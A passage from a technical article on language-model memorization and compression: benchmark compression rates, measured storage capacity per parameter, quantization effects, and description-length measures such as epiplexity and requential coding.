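The two quantities agree strikingly well, but they measure different things. The tree records where a text divides, not which words it contains, so nobody could recover a story from it. Random divisions produce nearly the same distribution of chunk sizes as meaningful ones. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out word choice, syntax and knowledge of the world, and that language models supplied both the trees and the code lengths. They interpret the match as evidence that the way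 meaning is organized accounts for a large part of a text's unpredictability. The match could also be partly a coincidence, because both quantities increase with the text's complexity.

### Text from July 2026

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measured code lengths on text too recent for most models to have seen. They regularly collect new samples of news, fiction, encyclopedia entries, scientific papers and computer code. The benchmark's July 2026 edition has 14 categories with 500 samples each. To treat all models alike, they cut every sample to at most 3,584 tokens and divided its code length by its size in bytes. They tested 80 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

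Gemma-4-31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, had the best average. The table compares its compression rates with those of SmolLM2-135M, one of the smallest models tested. The last two columns are for Gemma.

| Type of text | SmolLM2-135M | Gemma-4-31B | Bits per byte | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction | 13.38% | 9.17% | 0.73 | 11-fold |
| News | 11.44% | 7.46% | 0.60 | 13-fold |
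| English encyclopedia | 11.44% | 6.98% | 0.56 | 14-fold |
| Mathematics papers | 10.53% | 5.98% | 0.48 | 17-fold |
| Python code | 8.77% | 4.15% | 0.33 | 24-fold |
| C++ code | 6.93% | 3.16% | 0.25 | 32-fold |

The result for news is about equal to the lower bound from 1951, even though the model also had to predict capitals, digits and punctuation. One bit per character is therefore too high an estimate for much of today's English text. The two results are compatible because the 1951 experiment used a different kind of text and at most about 100 letters of context.

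Gemma has more than 200 times as many parameters as SmolLM2, but it reduced the average rate across all 14 categories only from 11.15% to 6.00%. A model with 135 million parameters can therefore exploit most of the redundancy in new text. Its weights would take up 270 megabytes at 16 bits each.

Tan and colleagues also tested longer passages from scientific papers, up to 32,768 bytes. Qwen3-8B's compression rate was 1.7 percentage points lower between 16 and 32 kilobytes into a paper than between one and two kilobytes. The decline seen on C4 therefore also occurs on new text, where memorization of the training data is a less likely explanation.

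Publication dates don't guarantee that a text is new to a model, because an earlier copy may have been online. A test set is also less likely to be new to models as it ages and developers train on it, so the benchmark needs new text at regular intervals.

### The limit for larger models

To see where larger models might lead, Tan and colleagues selected the 20 models that no other tested model of the same size or smaller could beat. With P as the number of parameters in billions, the compression rates of these models closely follow the curve

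compression rate (%) = 3.244 × P^(−0.304) + 5.016

The curve gives a rate of 8.3% for a model with one billion parameters and 5.4% for one with a trillion. The rate never falls below about 5%, or 0.40 bits per byte, however many parameters the model has.

That 5% does not measure the entropy of text. Tan and colleagues describe the curve as a summary of the best models in their pool and say its limit may change as they test new models. The 20 models range from 0.135 to 31 billion parameters, so the limit is a long extrapolation. The curve also depends only on model size, although better training data or longer context can reduce the rate too.

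The separate fits for each type of text show how uncertain these limits are. For English fiction, the curve through all 80 models levels off at 6.0%, but the curve through the best models levels off at 7.5%. If the text itself set the limit, it could not be higher for the best models than for the full set.

### Redundancy and the size of the weights

Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later version of Llama 3 8B, had an average compression rate of 6.79% in the July 2026 test. At that rate, the 67 TB of training text would shrink to about 4.5 TB, compared with 5.6 TB at Chinchilla's rate. That is more than 280 times the size of the weights. If all the text were as predictable as C++ code is to Gemma, it would shrink to about 2.1 TB.

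Better predictors will lower the estimates somewhat, but to make the coded text as small as the weights of Llama 3 8B, they would have to compress it to 0.024% of its original size, or about 0.002 bits per byte. Even Hilberg's original conjecture doesn't predict a rate that low for ordinary documents. On the curve that passes through 1.3 bits at 100 characters, the average falls to this level only after nearly 200 million characters of continuous text, or about 190 one-megabyte books, and most training documents are far shorter.

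Llama 3 8B's training text is 4,000 times larger than its weights, and redundancy explains only a factor of roughly 10 to 30 of that difference. Even the best available compression would leave the text more than a hundred times larger than the weights.

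## How many bits a parameter can store

Each parameter of Llama 3 8B takes up 16 bits, but it doesn't necessarily hold 16 bits of information about the training text. Many different settings of the weights give almost the same predictions, and training may never reach the most efficient one. Researchers therefore have to measure a parameter's capacity by experiment, and the cleanest experiments use meaningless training text.

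### Why random text isolates storage

Training can shorten the code for an English sentence because the model stores something about that sentence or because it learns English, which shortens the code for every English sentence. Nobody knows exactly what code length knowledge of English alone would give, so researchers can't separate the two effects using ordinary text.

Suppose instead that a program draws each token at random from a list of 2,048, all equally likely. Encoding each token takes log₂(2,048) = 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704. Because the draws are independent, neither earlier tokens nor other sequences help predict the next token. Without information about a particular sequence, no model can average fewer than 704 bits per sequence. If a trained model needs only 104 bits to encode a sequence, the other 600 must be in its weights.

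Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested their models on 1,024 random sequences that the models had not seen in training. The models compressed these sequences by less than 0.25 bits each, so practically all of their compression of the training sequences came from memorization.

### The plateau at 3.6 bits

Morris and colleagues extended this idea to ordinary text. They divide a model's information about its training data into generalization, which is knowledge of the process that produced the data, and unintended memorization, which is information about the particular dataset. To measure memorization of a text x, they compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge:

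memorization of x = max(0, code length of x under the reference − code length of x under the trained model)

If encoding a paragraph takes 300 bits with the reference and 220 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 80 bits of it. For random sequences the reference is exact, at 11 bits per token. For real text the reference is another language model, so the result depends partly on which one the researchers choose. This definition doesn't count digits of 2¹⁰⁰ that the model can work out, whereas tests that treat any text the model can produce as memorized would count them.

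The storage capacity of a model is the most information it can memorize from any dataset. To measure this, Morris and colleagues trained models of the GPT-2 design, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random datasets of many sizes. The models memorized the small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total number of bits memorized rose until it reached a maximum, after which adding sequences only reduced the number of bits memorized per sequence. The maximum was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. The same constant predicted how much a model would memorize with other sequence lengths and vocabularies, with an average error below 2%.

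Those models used 16-bit numbers. Averaged over models of different widths and depths, the capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. Doubling the precision therefore increased what the models stored by only 9%, and most of the bits in a parameter hold nothing about the training data. These capacities are lower bounds, because training doesn't always find the best weights.

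Training time also affects how much a model stores. When Tan, Du and Feng trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By then, doubling the training time added only a few percent. They also froze the model and trained only small sets of added weights, known as LoRA adapters, which stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. With about 37,000 trainable parameters, adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while adapters on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 2.03. Training on English text beforehand doesn't help a model store random strings. Adapters stored slightly more of them on a frozen model with random weights than on one trained on Wikipedia, once training could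 adjust the scale of the random model's outputs.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which models had to memorize random labels. Capacity again grew in proportion to model size, but at only 0.78 bits per parameter. The researchers didn't look for the point in training when the models stored the most, which may explain part of the gap. The proportional growth seems to be more general than the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter.

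### What happens with real text

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with 64-token sequences from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. They removed duplicates a second time, because cutting pages to 64 tokens had made 1–2% of the sequences identical.

On small datasets, the models memorized individual sequences. As the amount of data approached a model's capacity, the model's predictions of new text got worse. Once the data exceeded that capacity, the predictions improved and memorization declined. The change came at about 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the model. More data would help a model generalize even if its capacity were unlimited, so the improvement alone doesn't show that limited capacity caused it. The dependence on model size is better evidence, because a larger model can memorize more sequences before it reaches its capacity.

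The researchers also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and checked whether they completed the rest exactly. Models trained on very small datasets always did. As the dataset grew, the success rate fell to the rate for text the models had never seen, which was above zero because some sequences have endings that any good predictor would get right. On a large enough deduplicated dataset, generalization could therefore account for all the successful completions.

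That result describes the average sequence, and a few were very different. One model with 20 million parameters, trained on more English text than it could memorize, could repeat a stray Japanese sequence in full when given its first token. Of the twenty sequences it had memorized most, seventeen contained text in other languages. Knowing English does little to shorten the code for such a sequence, so the model has more to memorize.

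Morris and colleagues also tested whether they could use code length to tell if a passage had been in the training data. They derived a formula for the success rate from small models, then checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, where its predictions were mostly close. The formula implies that the test does no better than chance on an average passage once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B trained on about 1,900.

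### Facts in synthetic biographies

Random strings don't represent knowledge well, because people express knowledge in many ways and want to retrieve it by asking questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented people instead. A program randomly assigned each person a name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, then wrote these facts up as short biographies. The employer, chosen from 263 options, carries about 8 bits. All of a person's attributes, excluding the name, carry 47.6 bits.

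The measurement includes only the words that state a fact, so it excludes a standard phrase about receiving guidance from faculty members. If the model gives the right employer a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/263, it has learned about 7 of the 8 bits. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), the full version of the paper, explains that the facts have to be random because a designer could build any fixed dataset into the program, outside the trainable weights.

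After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in any wording, so a common fact such as the capital of the United States could have 1,000 exposures in a single pass through Wikipedia.

Models that saw a newly worded biography each time stored slightly more factual information than models that saw the same text 1,000 times, because the second group used some capacity to store the text's sentence structure. The models trained on varied wording could also answer questions about the facts. A fact that appears in forty differently worded articles therefore doesn't need forty times the space.

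When seven-eighths of the training tokens came from low-value "junk" text, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each fact, but only by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000. Adding a special token to the start of useful paragraphs reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. Models may therefore store much less than 1 bit per parameter for facts that are rare on the web.

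Training time may partly explain the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits. In the training run that Morris and colleagues used, a model with 6.86 million parameters and just enough random sequences to fill it saw each sequence more than 50,000 times. The biography models also had to learn how sentences express facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

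Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters, which could store 14 billion bits of facts, has room for all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They estimate that these sources contain 20.5 billion words and believe they hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits per word. Storing the exact text would take about 69 billion bits, about five times the model's capacity, assuming six bytes per word and the 0.56 bits per byte that Gemma-4-31B achieved on encyclopedia text.

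Even for facts, the number of bits a parameter can store depends heavily on which facts are counted and how often they occur. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, the database associated with Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### How far weights can be rounded

Developers often round the weights of a finished model to fewer bits, a process called quantization, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This also gives a separate check on capacity, because if rounding the weights to 8 bits each removes none of a model's knowledge, that knowledge can't have needed more than 8 bits per parameter.

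Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding weights to 8 bits had almost no effect, even on models storing the full 2 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The drop at 4 bits was much larger in the *Linger and Lose* experiments (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), which used similar biographies and a model labelled as having 25 million parameters. The table gives stored bits per parameter, with the better of two training schedules in the last column.

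| Precision of the weights | Rounded after training | Trained at that precision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | – | 1.72 |
| 8 bits | 1.67–1.71 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.12–0.17 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 0.90 |
| Three possible values (1.58 bits) | 0 | 0.41 |

A network of 4-bit weights can hold 1.23 bits per parameter if training takes the precision into account. Rounding the weights after training disturbs information stored in finer differences between them, so the failure of a rounded model doesn't prove that its knowledge needed more than 4 bits per parameter.

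The zeros don't prove that every fact was lost, either. The measurement adds up the code lengths of all six attributes, so a very confident wrong answer on one can cancel what the model knows about the others. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced one large drop to this effect. Under the usual training schedule, models with three-valued weights first gained capacity and then lost most of it. All of the additional error was on the month of birth, which the models had never learned to predict, and their other predictions were unchanged. The two researchers leave open how much knowledge those models actually lost.

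Average code length can miss reductions in capacity. With the usual schedule, moving from 16-bit to three-valued weights raised the 25-million-parameter model's loss by only 0.46 nats per token but cut its measured capacity to an eleventh of the original.

Recall of real text shows a similar threshold. Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, took passages that three Pythia models, a family with public training data, were known to have memorized. Each model received the first 32 tokens and had to produce the next 32 exactly. At 8 bits, the models kept at least 97% of the passages they could originally complete. The results at 4 bits, using a common format called NF4, were much worse:

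| Model size | Passages kept | General prediction kept |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 72% | 96% |

The last column is the original perplexity divided by the new one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss and rises as predictions get worse. In every case, exact recall declined more than general prediction. Sasi suggests that exact recall depends on finely tuned weights, while general ability is spread more redundantly. He also argues that larger models keep more of their memorized text. The largest model did keep the most, but the middle one kept less than the smallest, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

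Rare facts seem to be the most easily lost. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports tests on 2,000 trivia questions. The researchers rounded the models' activations, the intermediate numbers they compute while reading, rather than the weights. Even with the best 4-bit settings, each model missed 139 to 164 questions that it had answered correctly before rounding, and correctly answered only 44 to 58 that it had missed. Questions that fewer models could answer were the most likely to be lost.

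Some evidence suggests that rounding a model's weights can damage skills as well as facts. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) finds that reasoning depends most on precision, perhaps because small errors accumulate over many steps. Memorized knowledge depends more on calibration, which uses sample text to choose how to round. Across these studies, 8 bits per parameter are enough for nearly everything a model recalls, which is consistent with a capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

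### A logarithmic law that leaves out the largest table

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues at Purdue University published *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, whose result seems to imply far greater capacity. They trained single-layer models on random facts such as "(Paris, capital of, France)". For each number of facts, they searched for the narrowest model that could memorize them all, where width is the number of values the model uses to represent a token.

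The required width grew very slowly. For N facts, it closely followed

width = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Increasing the number of facts from 45 to 49,920 raised the width only from about 3 to 19. A power law didn't fit the measurements. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier studies indicated.

The formula describes the width, and their headline parameter counts cover only the body of the network, its attention and feed-forward layers. A model also has an embedding table, which stores one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. In the main experiment, every person, place or other entity was a token of its own, so the table grew along with the number of facts. The paper's analysis reports both counts:

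| Facts | Width | Body parameters | Table parameters | Bits in the facts | Bits per body parameter | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 183 | 60 | 176 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 6,257 | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 2,680 | 29,900 | 68,780 | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 4,617 | 316,200 | 700,000 | 151.6 | 2.18 |

In the last row, each fact requires a choice among 16,640 entities, or about 14 bits, for a total of 700,000 bits. The body has only about 74,000 bits at 16 bits per parameter and 148,000 at 32, so it can't contain the facts however it stores them. The table makes up 99% of the parameters and must hold most of the information. With the table included, the weights total about 5.1 million bits at 16 bits per parameter, seven times as many as the facts contain.

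Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter in their six largest experiments, and the figure showed signs of levelling off. This is almost exactly the capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

Another of their experiments tested a smaller table. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used fewer entities and more relations, such as "capital of". With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 of each, the vocabulary was 48 times smaller, but the model needed a width of 45, and its body grew from about 500 parameters to 25,000. The facts also contained fewer bits, because choosing among 96 entities takes fewer bits than choosing among 9,216. Dividing the bits in the facts by all the parameters gives 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Most of the storage had moved from the table to the body, with little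 change in capacity per parameter.

The required width in the study depended heavily on the training method. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, it grew roughly as N to the power of 0.75, much faster than with the fuller search and up to 40,000 exposures. Facts that follow a pattern also needed less width. If every fact of the form "A is a sibling of B" comes with "B is a sibling of A", a model can store one and derive the other.

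Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer can memorize labels for N sequences with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. But each parameter in their construction needs about √N bits. A million yes-or-no labels would therefore take on the order of a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each, or a million bits in total. The total can't be much less, because there are 2ᴺ ways to assign N such labels, and each needs a different setting of the weights. Real models store each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so they can't make up for having fewer parameters by using more bits for each.

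### The storage budget

With a capacity per parameter and a code length per token, it is possible to estimate how much of its training text a model like Llama 3 8B could hold. At 3.7 bits per token, the code length of English stories under Llama 3.3 70B:

- training text: 15 trillion tokens × 3.7 bits ≈ 5.5 × 10¹³ bits
- weights: 8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits

The weights can therefore hold about one part in 1,900 of the information in the text, or 0.002 bits per token. If they stored only exact copies, they could hold about 8 billion tokens, or about 35 GB of plain text, leaving no room for grammar, arithmetic or anything else.

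Different assumptions change the result by less than a factor of five for this model, and larger models can hold more:

| Assumptions | Largest share of the text |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 3.6 bits each | 1 part in 1,900 |
| Same model, 2 bits per parameter | 1 in 3,500 |
| Same model, all 16 bits of every parameter usable | 1 in 430 |
| Same model at 3.6 bits, text compressed to 6.79% | 1 in 1,300 |
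| 70 billion parameters, 3.6 bits each | 1 in 220 |
| 405 billion parameters, 3.6 bits each | 1 in 40 |

The fourth row uses the compression rate that Llama 3.1 8B achieved on new text in July 2026. The other rows use 3.7 bits per token, and all assume 15 trillion tokens. No experiment has measured capacity directly at these sizes. The random-string models had at most 20 million parameters and the biography models 500 million, so the estimates for larger models assume that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size.

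The calculation also counts every copy of a repeated text as new information. If a 100-token licence notice appears on a thousand web pages, it counts as 370,000 bits, although a model needs to store its 370 bits only once. If half of all training tokens were exact copies of the other half, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 1/950 of the text left after removing the copies. More than 99.9% of the tokens would have to be copies for everything to fit.

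Repetition has a larger effect on which texts a model retains. An average of 0.002 bits per token is only 0.2 bits for a 100-token passage, far too little to reproduce it. But a model can divide its capacity unevenly. It could store one passage in 1,900 completely and nothing specific about the rest, and training favors the passages that occur most often. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes evidence that models assemble memorized text even from passages that only partly overlap. Removing exact duplicates from the training data therefore still leaves some texts effectively repeated many times.

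## How much structure training moves from text into the weights

Llama 3 8B can hold only about 1/1,900 of the information in its training text, but the patterns in that text may make up an even smaller share. If so, a model could learn every pattern and lose only detail. To test this, researchers have to count the bits of pattern separately from the bits of detail.

### Two-part codes

The Hutter Prize adds the size of the model to the code length of the text given the model. Statisticians call a description of this form a two-part code. Under the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model has the smallest total.

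At that minimum, a pattern belongs in the model only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. Suppose a spelling rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves two bits each time it applies. Including it makes the total 600 bits longer if it applies 200 times in a text, but 19,000 bits shorter if it applies 10,000 times. A telephone number that appears once doesn't belong in the model, because storing it there only moves its bits from one part of the code to the other. The first part of the best code therefore measures structural information, and the second measures unpredictable detail. More text justifies a larger first part, because rarer patterns then occur often enough to save more bits than they take to describe.

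### Kolmogorov complexity and unlimited computation

The most general measure of the information in a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, so that string has a very low complexity. Almost all strings of a million bits have a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length.

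Kolmogorov complexity doesn't separate structure from noise. A million coin flips have a higher complexity than a novel of the same length, although the flips contain nothing to learn. A refinement called sophistication counts only the bits needed to describe a set in which the string is a typical member. But a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin implies that nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), that constant is often no more than a few thousand bits.

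Both definitions also put no limit on how long a program can run. Suppose a secure generator expands a secret 256-bit key into a billion random-looking bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. But without the key, the output would be indistinguishable from noise to any language model that people could train, so the model would need the full billion bits to encode it.

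### Reading learned information off a loss curve

The compression program *tufazip* doesn't need to send its trained weights, because the decoder trains an identical network on each passage right after decoding it. This method, called prequential coding, leaves the receiver with both the text and the trained model. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the passages' code lengths, each measured just before the network trains on that passage. This sum is the area under the loss curve.

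Researchers estimate how many of those bits describe the model by subtracting the code length of the same text under the finished model. If five passages take 100, 70, 60, 55 and 52 bits, a total of 337, and the finished model would need 50 bits for each, a total of 250, then the network learned an estimated 87 bits. This estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is large only when the loss keeps falling for a long time. It is zero for random text, because the loss never falls, and small for very repetitive text, because the loss falls almost at once.

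Finzi and colleagues point out that this area isn't rigorously an upper bound on the information in the model, although researchers often treat it as one. The total is an upper bound on the information in the text and model together, but the amount subtracted from it may be too large, because a better method might use the finished model to encode the text in fewer bits. The area could then be too small. In their experiments, though, the area seemed too large, since it was typically several times larger than the length of a code that describes a model exactly.

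### The Chinchilla calculation

When DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022, it also published a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and a finite amount of text. If the loss partway through training also follows this formula, the first two terms are the same throughout the run and cancel in the subtraction. Adding up what remains over all D tokens gives

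information learned ≈ B × D^(1−β) × β/(1−β)

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, the estimated amount of structure that training moved into its weights is 8.9 × 10¹⁰ nats, or about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits. That is 16 GB, or 1.8 bits per parameter.

The constants need checking because the formula raises a number in the trillions to a power that depends on β. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the results from DeepMind's plots and found that the published formula fitted the data badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants added a substantial bias.

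| Constants | B | β | Information learned | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 410.7 | 0.28 | 16 GB | 1.8 |
| Published, less rounded | 411.5 | 0.285 | 14 GB | 1.6 |
| Corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 | 11 GB | 1.25 |

The corrected B is five times larger, but the higher β more than offsets this. DeepMind's parameter counts were another possible source of error. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that refitting the formula with three different counts didn't significantly change any of the constants.

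Under either fit, Chinchilla's final loss is a little under 2 nats per token, or about 2.8 bits. On this estimate, a two-part code for the 1.4 trillion tokens of training text would need 11 to 16 GB for the model and about 490 GB for the remaining detail, so the model would be 2–3% of the total.

For Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives 88 GB with the published constants and 49 GB with the corrected ones. Both are impossible, because the weights occupy only 16 GB. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so its result can exceed what a small model can hold. DeepMind also fitted the law to runs of at most 500 billion tokens. And the area includes everything the network learned during training, even if later training erased it. For a small model with a very long training run, the size of the weights file is the better upper bound.

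Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, measured the area on real loss curves instead. They used Pythia models at points in training where each had read about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had found that this ratio is compute-optimal, meaning it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The information learned grew roughly as the square root of model size, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text learned only about three times as much. The Chinchilla law predicts four to five times as much. The loss curve flattens during training, so each further token adds less information.

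For every Pythia model, the estimate was higher than the 4 bits per parameter that rounded weights would take up. Extending the fitted curve to 70 billion parameters gives about 2.3 bits per parameter, not far above the Chinchilla results.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues turned the two-part code into a measure for observers with limited computing power. Consider only programs that can calculate the probability of a dataset, and generate similar data, within a time limit T. Among these, let P* be the program that minimizes

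length of the program + expected code length of the data under the program

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the expected code length of the data under P* is the data's time-bounded entropy. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity and maximum entropy. The output of a cryptographically secure generator has practically the same values, because a program without the key can't predict it better than coin flips within a realistic time limit.

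Finzi and colleagues illustrated the measure with rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbors. Eight bits are enough to specify the rule. The researchers trained transformers to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both small. Under rule 30, they learned nothing, and the data was all entropy. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the epiplexity was high. The programs that generated the three datasets were almost the same length, so a program's length doesn't determine how much a model can learn from its output.

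Predicting data can even require skills that producing it doesn't. In another experiment, a program drew a random table of probabilities for eight symbols and used it to generate a sequence. The models received the table with some entries hidden. They learned to use the visible entries and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far, although the generating program contained no estimation procedure. Epiplexity was highest when the models needed both skills. A detective novel poses a similar problem, since the author can choose the culprit first but a reader has to infer who it was.

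The answer also depends on how much computation is available. In a test with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. With a small budget, direct prediction worked better, and the models learned more and more about the moving patterns that the rule produces. Above a certain budget, simulating the rule step by step worked better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly because the models needed only a short rule instead of a long list of patterns. For natural data, however, Finzi and colleagues expect more computation to reveal more structure at any realistic budget.

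The order of the data also affects how much structure models extract. Records of chess games were harder to predict when they gave the final position before the moves, but models extracted more structure from them than from records in the usual order. After further training, these models were also better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

The researchers compared text with other data by training models of up to 160 million parameters on up to five billion tokens of web text, chess games or small greyscale images. Structure was a tiny share of the information in all three. Web text had the most structure and images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values.

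For larger datasets, they combined the area method with published scaling laws. In the limit of unlimited computing power, their formula and constants give these amounts for a trillion tokens of each kind:

| Data | Structure | Unpredictable detail | Structure as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 11 GB | 333 GB | 3.3% |
| Video, coded as visual patches | 0.9 GB | 208 GB | 0.45% |
| Images, coded as visual patches | 1.7 GB | 600 GB | 0.29% |
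| Images, raw pixels | 0.6 GB | 416 GB | 0.15% |

The rows compare equal numbers of tokens, but a text token covers several characters, while a raw image token is a single pixel value. This difference can't fully explain why text came first, because text also came first in the smaller experiment, where each character was a token. The text row uses the published Chinchilla constants, so it has the same weaknesses as the calculation for Chinchilla itself.

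### Requential coding

A prequential code has to reproduce the exact training text, including all its unpredictable detail. Most of that detail makes no difference to the finished model, since another sample of similar text would have trained it about as well. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, take advantage of this with two networks, called the teacher and the student:

1. The teacher trains on real text. The student starts untrained, and the sender and receiver have identical copies of it.
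2. The student generates numbered batches of text, using a random-number generator whose starting value both sides know.
3. The sender chooses one batch, following a rule that makes the chosen batches as varied and as likely as if the teacher had written them.
4. The sender transmits only the number of that batch. The receiver generates the same batch, and both train their copies of the student on it.

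After many rounds the receiver has the trained student, without having received the teacher, the weights or any real text. If the teacher's probabilities are q and the student's are p, each round takes about Σ q × log₂(q/p) bits. The same formula gives the extra bits due to a model's errors.

Suppose the student gives "cup" and "pot" a probability of 1/2 each, while the teacher gives them 3/4 and 1/4. Sending a particular word using the student's probabilities takes one bit. Sending any word drawn from the teacher's probabilities, rather than a particular one, takes about 0.19 bits on average, plus an overhead that is negligible for batches of more than 100,000 tokens. Where the teacher and student give the same probabilities, sending a word takes almost no bits, however unpredictable the word is.

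Nobody could send a large model this way in practice, because the number of batches to search grows exponentially with the bits per message. But the code's length can be calculated without a search. Qiu and colleagues did this by sampling the batches directly from the teacher and adding up the bits, which took 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training.

They first compared methods on models with 100 million parameters and two billion training tokens. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code, and it encoded the whole model in less than 4 bits per parameter. The prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each. For compute-optimal models, the requential code used about 1 bit per parameter. Except among the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell steadily as models grew, up to the largest at a billion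 parameters.

A description of the model that takes 1 bit per parameter is one-sixteenth the length of a file of its 16-bit weights. This supports Wolfram's guess that the weights are far from the shortest description of what a network has learned.

Larger models even had shorter total codes at equal loss. Qiu and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on web text and counted the bits each had received when it reached the final loss of the smallest. Models with more parameters needed fewer bits, because larger networks learn more from each batch and the teacher has less to correct. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks also reduced the number of bits, although it multiplied the number of parameters. Part of the advantage comes from extra computation, since the receiver has to train the larger network too. The small models may therefore have shorter codes that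 nobody has found yet.

The code describes the student, which only approximates an ordinarily trained model. The code also never gets shorter during training, even when the student loses something it learned earlier.

### What a short description guarantees

A short description limits how much a model can owe to luck. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) descriptions of at most L bits. If the training examples greatly outnumber those bits, it is unlikely that any model with such a short description fits the examples well by chance and then does badly on new ones. For n independent examples, a standard bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

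expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √((L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where Δ is the range of possible losses.

Tokens in a document depend on each other, so only whole documents could count as independent examples. A modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Researchers have obtained meaningful bounds of this kind only by compressing models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance.

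Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues instead proved a bound for individual tokens. Let C be the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Leaving out a negligible term for the confidence level, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

C × ln V + (Σ + √2) × √C

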